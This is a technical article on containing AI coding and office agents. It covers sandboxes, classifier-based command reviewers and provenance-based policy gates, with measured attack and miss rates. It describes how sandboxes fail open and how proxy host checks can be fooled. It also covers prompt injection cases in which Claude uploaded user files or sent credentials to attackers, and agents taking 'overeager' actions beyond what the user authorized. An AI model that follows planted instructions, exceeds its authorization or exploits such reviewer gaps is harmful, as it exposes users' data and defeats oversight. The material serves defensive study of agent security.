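Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's built-in file tools follow the permission rules instead, and if the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop. MCP servers and hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set points, also run outside the sandbox. Anthropic notes that running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine would restrict all of these too.

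The sandbox can also fail open. If it cannot start, for example because a required package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can change a setting so that Claude Code stops instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox. This normally requires the user's approval, so the protection again depends on someone reading a prompt. Administrators can also disable these reruns.

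The network proxy has a weakness that the kernel's file checks do not have. It permits or blocks each connection based on the host name the program gives it, without decrypting the traffic. The encrypted request can name a different host, and the receiving service may act on that name instead. This is a parser differential between the proxy and the service. A proxy that decrypts the traffic could compare the two names, and Anthropic lets users install one, but it could also read everything the commands send, and each sandbox would have to trust its certificate.

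Codex has a related problem when users turn on network access and restrict it to certain domains. Codex looks up a domain's numeric address and refuses to connect if it belongs to a private network, but the domain's owner could change the address between this check and the connection. OpenAI acknowledges that the check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that a complete fix would require connecting to the same address Codex checked. Garfinkel's remedy for Janus followed the same principle.

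### What Anthropic revised

According to Anthropic, the Claude website, Claude Code and Claude Cowork (a desktop agent for office work) have different containment designs because their users differ. A developer can often judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers cannot, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files take effect before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings and ran the hook at startup, before it displayed the prompt for the user to confirm trust in the folder. It now waits for the user's answer before parsing or running anything from the project's settings.

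Another revision followed a report about Cowork. The virtual machine could connect to Anthropic's own servers, since the product cannot work without them. A planted file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network filter let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist.

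The filter had read the destination correctly, so the fault was in the policy. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing every function available there. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests with that machine's own session token. The proxy has to be inside because Anthropic's servers cannot tell apart requests from Cowork and those from other customers.

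Cowork at first ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so it stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. To make it more reliable, Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Anthropic considers the security effect of moving the agent minimal, since the virtual machine still confines the code. However, the MCP servers now have to be trusted like any other installed software.

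Isolation also prevents companies' security software, which monitors programs on each computer, from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterward, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic's general lesson is that standard components held up while its own additions failed. This is plausible, because attackers have tested widely used virtual machines and system call filters for years. But the Cowork incident is a poor example, since a standard proxy with the same allowlist would have let the same upload through.

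An internal test gives stronger support for containment in general. A researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that mixed ordinary setup steps with a request for Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so a reviewer that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. File limits could have kept the credentials out of reach, and network limits could have blocked the upload.

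### Models that review commands

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a model that can approve commands in place of a person. Claude Code's version, auto mode, has been the default for new sessions on several paid plans since August 2026. The user's permission rules still apply first, except that Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to let any code run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with two stages. The first decides quickly and leans toward blocking. The second reviews only the actions that the first would block, and reasons about each one before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first would have blocked. The miss rate on real "overeager"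 actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a call, and keeps out instructions planted in files and web pages. The classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but probably not code that was already in the project. It also can't tell whether the agent found a job's ID in a query or made it up. Rules about where data came from address that problem more directly.

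Codex sends an action to its reviewer only when the action needs approval, usually because it would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages. This gives it more context than Anthropic's classifier has, but also exposes it more to planted text.

The table shows the share of dangerous actions that each reviewer missed in the companies' published tests.

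| Reviewer | Test cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, after improvements | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
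| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 0.7% |

The two companies used different test cases, so their rates are not directly comparable. The 17% figure comes from real sessions, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. OpenAI's 0.7% covers attacks that ran external code, stole secrets or uploaded data. The miss rate was 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block.

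In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the overeager cases, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. A better shell parser would not have prevented these mistakes, because the classifier had interpreted the command correctly.

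In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have helped very little. Auto mode compares well partly because the testers did so badly. Anthropic also commissioned an evaluation in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

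A sandbox can remove the need to review most actions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected in March 2026 that a model's decisions are not deterministic. He preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. Neither company claims that its reviewer guarantees safety. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which their reviewer could be misled. A harmful action that stays inside the sandbox may also never reach that reviewer.

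Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment tested approvals during routine coding, so the results do not show how well someone would judge a single important change with time to study it.

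## Policy gates for tool calls

A sandbox limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, but it can't separate legitimate bank transfers from fraudulent ones. An agent that pays bills needs access to the bank, and a payment to a thief uses the same tool and connection as a payment to the electricity company. A guard has to distinguish the two using the call itself and whatever information it has about the task.

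Published guards of this kind differ in how much their designers must know about an attack in advance. Aegis searches for patterns of known attacks. NOMOS enforces a company's written policy, and ToolFence enforces permissions derived from the user's request. CaMeL, FIDES and FORGE track where the data in a call came from.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the electricity company, whose account number is 1001, and to check the inbox for messages about the bill. A stranger's email in the inbox leads the agent to use a different account, and the agent makes this call:

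```json
{"name": "send_money", "arguments": {"recipient": "9009", "amount": 100}}
```

The JSON is valid, and the guard and the bank parse it the same way. A parse-once design would deliver it to the bank exactly as the guard approved it. The text contains nothing suspicious either, because 9009 is an ordinary account number.

The call is harmful because of its provenance, meaning where its values came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance records, treats the source of each argument as a separate question from whether the agent may use the tool. A provenance rule for payments might allow only recipients that the user has named or paid before.

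The table shows the results of applying three kinds of rule to this call and two legitimate ones. In the last column, the user has asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the account number appears only in that file.

| Rule | 1001, named by the user | 9009, from the stranger's email | 2002, from the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures of known attacks | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Allowlist of tools that includes `send_money` | Allow | Allow | Allow |
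| Provenance rule | Allow | Block | Block |

Only the provenance rule stops the theft, but it also stops a payment the user wanted. An allowlist of accounts would have a similar effect, since someone would have to add each new payee before the agent could pay it. It is hard to allow account 2002 without also allowing 9009 when the agent found both numbers in documents that someone else wrote.

### Searching the arguments for known attacks

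Aegis is the design most like a web application firewall. Its client library pauses each tool call and sends it to a gateway, which extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting. The gateway compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories. Seven patterns cover SQL injection, in which text inserted into a database query changes what the query does. The others cover file paths that lead outside a permitted folder, shell commands, prompt injection, sensitive files, data theft and personal data.

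The gateway then checks the call against the operator's rules and allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. It extracts at most 10,000 pieces of text from a call. If a call exceeds this limit or the nesting limit, Aegis flags it as suspicious, whereas Cloudflare's firewall let the unsearched part of a long request through.

Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis on 48 attacks based on published lists and benchmarks, and it blocked all of them. It found attacks nested 9 and 20 levels deep, and flagged one at level 50 because it could not read that far. Among 500 harmless calls, it raised six false alarms, all on legitimate database queries that used the word OR to combine conditions. Operators can relax the matching pattern for a particular tool. The checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

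Like any denylist, Aegis may miss new variants, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Some attacks got past it in Dang's tests of the tool-call automaton. The payment to 9009 matches none of the seven categories. If Aegis held it for review anyway, the reviewer would see the tool, the arguments and any risk signals, but not where the account number came from.

### Compiling a written policy

A company may already have written rules for its staff, such as a ban on paying unknown recipients. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into a gate in four passes:

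1. The compiler splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model converts each clause into candidate rules. It must choose their conditions from a list that a person has prepared, and it does the whole task five times.
3. The compiler checks whether each candidate can work with the available tools. It repairs or rejects those that can't, and keeps the rules that a majority of the five attempts produced.
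4. The compiler writes out the final rules, each with the clause it came from.

Only the second pass uses a model. While the agent runs, ordinary code checks each call in a few microseconds. The code uses only facts from tool results and the user's messages, not the agent's claims. If the agent wrongly concludes from planted text that the user has approved a transfer, the gate still has no record of an approval.

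Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. The third pass repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline (37%) and 7 of 53 for the retailer (13%).

| Problem with the candidate rule | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| It covered every tool, and the compiler could not narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| It checked an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
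| It required a step that none of the tools could perform | 5 | 0 |
| It required the user's confirmation just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| It blocked the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

The last problem would have stopped the retail agent. The policy requires the agent to identify each customer at the start. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers. The compiler repaired the rule by exempting those two.

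In a separate trial, Yu and colleagues turned off all the checks. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work.

A rule can pass these checks and still misstate the policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that banned payment requests when a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Another error remained in the final airline rules, which blocked some cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

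Even so, the gate greatly reduced violations. Without it, 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls broke the policy, compared with 2.6% of those the gate let through. For the retailer's agent, the share fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Yu and colleagues measured violations using handwritten rules that were separate from the gate.

### Attacks stopped and work lost on AgentDojo

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Each attacked run combines an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal planted in data the agent will read. The benchmark measures how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

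AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four suites. The table gives their results with Gemma 4 26B as the agent. The last two columns come from runs without attacks.

| Suite | Attacks that succeeded, no gate | With NOMOS | Tasks completed, no gate | With NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
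| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Three rules were enough for the nine attack goals in banking, because seven of the goals depended on paying an unfamiliar recipient. The provenance rule from the example blocked those seven. It also refused a legitimate payment to an account that appeared only in a bill, just as it would refuse 2002.

The zero in the banking result excludes 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the agent made a payment because of the planted text but sent it to someone the user had paid before. The rules allowed these payments, and AgentDojo did not count them because the attacker's goal was not met.

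In the travel suite, five of 140 attacks succeeded. Four needed only a recommendation in the agent's answer, which a tool-call gate cannot block. The fifth created a calendar event that the user hadn't requested. The policy prohibited this, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change.

The Slack agent lost most of its usefulness because its ordinary tasks often involve acting on something it has just read. For example, a user may ask it to summarize an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. Because the user didn't give the article's address, the rule treats it like one planted by an attacker. Yu and colleagues concede that "this cost cannot be tuned away" as long as the rule allows only targets the user named.

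They argue that the kind of work predicts how many user tasks a strict gate will prevent the agent from completing. A strict gate suits payments and bookings, where users usually name the recipient or venue, but it prevents too many tasks to be practical for open-ended messaging. The drops in task completion in banking and travel are small enough to be chance, since those suites have only 16 and 20 tasks. During attacks, the banking agent completed slightly more user tasks with the gate (67.4%) than without it (64.9%), because a blocked attack no longer distracted it from the user's request.

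### Permission for one payment

NOMOS applies the same rules to every task, but a guard can also create permissions for each request. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) proposes a system in which a separate model reads the user's request and a list of reviewed tools, but never emails, web pages or other outside text. The model writes a set of permissions, each of which specifies a tool, how many times the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. A permission may require an argument to match a value in the request or to come from the output of a particular tool.

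Ordinary code then checks every call. A call runs only if it matches a permission, its arguments have the right sources, the task has reached the right stage and the permission has uses left. For the electricity bill, the agent would have permission for one payment of $100 to 1001. The call to pay 9009 would fail, and so would a second payment to 1001.

If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the permission can specify that file as the source of the account number. The payment to 2002 then passes, while an account number from an unrelated email fails. This is more precise than blocking every number the user did not name. It would still allow a number that an attacker had inserted into the bill, because that number would come from the approved source.

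Li and colleagues tested the argument checks on Agent Security Bench, using Llama 3.3 70B. Without any defense, 45.4% of attacks succeeded. ToolFence's tool permissions alone reduced this by about half, to 24.0%, and adding the argument checks reduced it to 5.1%.

If the first set of permissions omits a legitimate step, a second isolated model can approve an additional permission, which the ordinary code enforces like the others. Without this option, the agent completed 35.8% of user tasks under attack instead of 44.3%.

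With this flexibility, security again depends partly on a model's judgment. On AgentLAB, the benchmark of long attacks, 29.4% of attacks still succeeded against ToolFence with Qwen3-max, compared with 76.3% without a defense. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a harmful step appears necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may then grant too broad a permission.

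### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program that calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads outside text and extracts values for the program. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

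Text in an email can't add a payment to the program, because the planning model never reads it. But the text can still supply a false value for a payment already in the program, so the interpreter has to check the arguments too. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks succeeded that were of the kind CaMeL was designed to stop. CaMeL used almost three times as much text input and output as the undefended agent.

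*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which gives every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other marks it as public or secret. When the agent combines data, the result takes the more restrictive labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. The block below traces the trust label through the bill payment.

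```
User's request          "Pay the bill in this file"      trusted
Tool result             text of the bill                 untrusted
Value from the result   account 2002                     untrusted
Tool call               send_money to 2002               blocked if the policy

needs a trusted recipient
```

Simple labels create a problem for agents. Once a model has read one untrusted email, that email may influence anything it writes afterward. A strict guard would then have to block all its later payments, including the one to 1001.

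FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The main model sees only a variable's name and can pass the contents to another tool without reading them. If it needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools reads the text and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that it keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's input, which lets the guard permit more actions.

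With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues also found that, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. With the policy checks turned off, the variables caused FIDES to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent.

### Checking the conversation or the argument

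Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which leaves the agent's design unchanged. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Operators write rules about this graph in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. A strict rule for payments could look like this, where `:-` means "if":

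```
Untrusted(x)  :-  FromStranger(x).
Untrusted(x)  :-  DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Deny(call)    :-  Payment(call), Untrusted(call).
```

The first two lines mark an event as untrusted if it came from a stranger or depends on an untrusted event. The third blocks any untrusted payment. FORGE links each message from the model to everything the model had read by then, so the rule would block even the payment to 1001 once the agent had opened the stranger's email.

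A more precise rule would check where the recipient's account number came from instead of checking the whole conversation. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches within FORGE, using GPT-4o. They implemented FIDES's label policy and wrote a provenance policy that checks each action and its arguments. Both kept attack success on AgentDojo below 1% when the agent also received reminders of the user's request. The agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks with the provenance policy and 33.2% with the label policy.

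Checking individual arguments did better in this comparison, but 33.2% is not a fair estimate for FIDES itself. Palumbo and colleagues applied its policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, whereas FIDES hides untrusted text in variables to avoid unnecessary blocking. Even the provenance policy lowered task completion, which was 83.7% with the reminders alone.

### Who writes the policy

Critics can object that these designs leave the hard part of the problem to whoever writes the rules. Palumbo and colleagues accept that FORGE will permit an unsafe action if the policy permits it. A language model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but it may omit or misread a clause, so the researchers check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the original text.

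They also require operators to finalize the policy before the agent starts, so that no model writes security rules during a task. This gives up some of ToolFence's ability to adapt to new requests. In return, a person can inspect all the rules before the agent uses them.

Researchers who know a benchmark's attacks may also write policies that happen to fit them. Yu and colleagues reply that τ²-bench came with its own policies, which nobody had written to stop particular attacks, and NOMOS still greatly reduced violations. This is good evidence for the compiler, but those tests measured violations of company rules, not prompt injection. Their other reply, that three banking rules covered nine attack goals, is more relevant to AgentDojo.

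They concede that this defense is weaker for the other three suites, where several policy clauses name the things the attacks target. They also revised the banking policy after it blocked ordinary tasks, so the 70.8% completion rate may be higher than an untuned policy would achieve.

### Wrong and missing labels

A provenance rule is only as good as its information about sources. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark that includes a test of CaMeL, required writing policies for the actions and assigning a trust label to each field in the tools' results. One label per result would be too coarse, because a bank record, for example, may contain both an account number from the bank and a note from a stranger.

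Narisetty and colleagues regard this labeling as a neglected weakness of the approach. They note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so it fails open when someone forgets a label. They also question the common assumption that everything in the user's message is trustworthy, because users can paste text from elsewhere.

Li and colleagues encountered this problem in a test of ToolFence's permissions. The full set of checks let through five of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The provenance check passed the number because it came from the user. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of the method.

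NOMOS has a related weakness because it trusts the transaction history. Anyone who can get an entry into that history may become a known payee. Yu and colleagues advise policy writers to limit which entries count or to require the user's confirmation. AgentDojo can't test this weakness, because its attacks change only the free text in existing records.

### Attackers who know the defense

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks that researchers chose before testing the defense. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) cautions against treating a low success rate on such attacks as robustness. Narisetty and colleagues point to twelve earlier defenses, mostly detectors and specially trained or prompted models, many with reported attack success rates near zero. When other researchers designed attacks for each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time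 against most of the defenses.

A gate with fixed rules may be harder to defeat because an attacker can't get past it just by rewording a message, and has to find a harmful call that the rules permit. To test this, Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent, a gate whose rules restrict the tools and arguments for each task. Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote for it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a small model and a single attack template, and they say the result does not establish that such gates are robust.

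Yu and colleagues tried a similar test on NOMOS with planted text that falsely claimed the user had approved the change. None of 144 attempts sent money to the attacker, though in seven the agent paid a known payee. The attack changed only text, not the structured data. They describe it as an internal stress test, and an outside team might find weaknesses the designers overlooked.

### Which results are comparable

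Three of the studies each tested several defenses with the same agent on the same AgentDojo tasks. Readers can compare the rows below within a study, but not across studies.

| Study and agent | Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B, banking only | None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| | Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| | NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |
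| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| | CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| | ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, GPT-4o with reminders | Reminders only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| | Allowlist of tools chosen for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| | FORGE with FIDES's label policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| | FORGE with the provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The studies used different attacks and different models. Li and colleagues averaged six styles of planted text, while the other two teams each used one style for the results in the table. CaMeL's results show how much the model can matter. CaMeL lost seven percentage points in its best-known test and 23 in the test by Li and colleagues. Yu and colleagues report that in the main evaluation by CaMeL's designers, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations.

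Each team also ran its competitors' systems itself, which may favor its own design. Li and colleagues found that CaMeL took about 13 times as long to run as an undefended agent, and ToolFence 1.6 times as long. Yu and colleagues could run only the version of Progent in which a model writes the rules for each task. In most of the attacks that succeeded against it, the request was to pay a bill but did not name the account, so the generated rules could not specify the recipient. The suite has only 16 tasks, so the difference in how many Progent and NOMOS completed could be due to chance.

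AgentDojo's scoring can overstate how often attacks succeed against a gate, because for some goals it counts an attack as successful if the agent attempts the harmful calls, even when the gate blocks them. When Yu and colleagues repeated the Slack test with Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's attack success rate was 10.5%, although NOMOS had blocked every harmful call. Palumbo and colleagues corrected for this in their own results, which reduced the rate for the provenance policy from 0.9% to 0.2%.

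The 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues used for Aegis are not part of AgentDojo, so that perfect score can't be compared with any row in the table.
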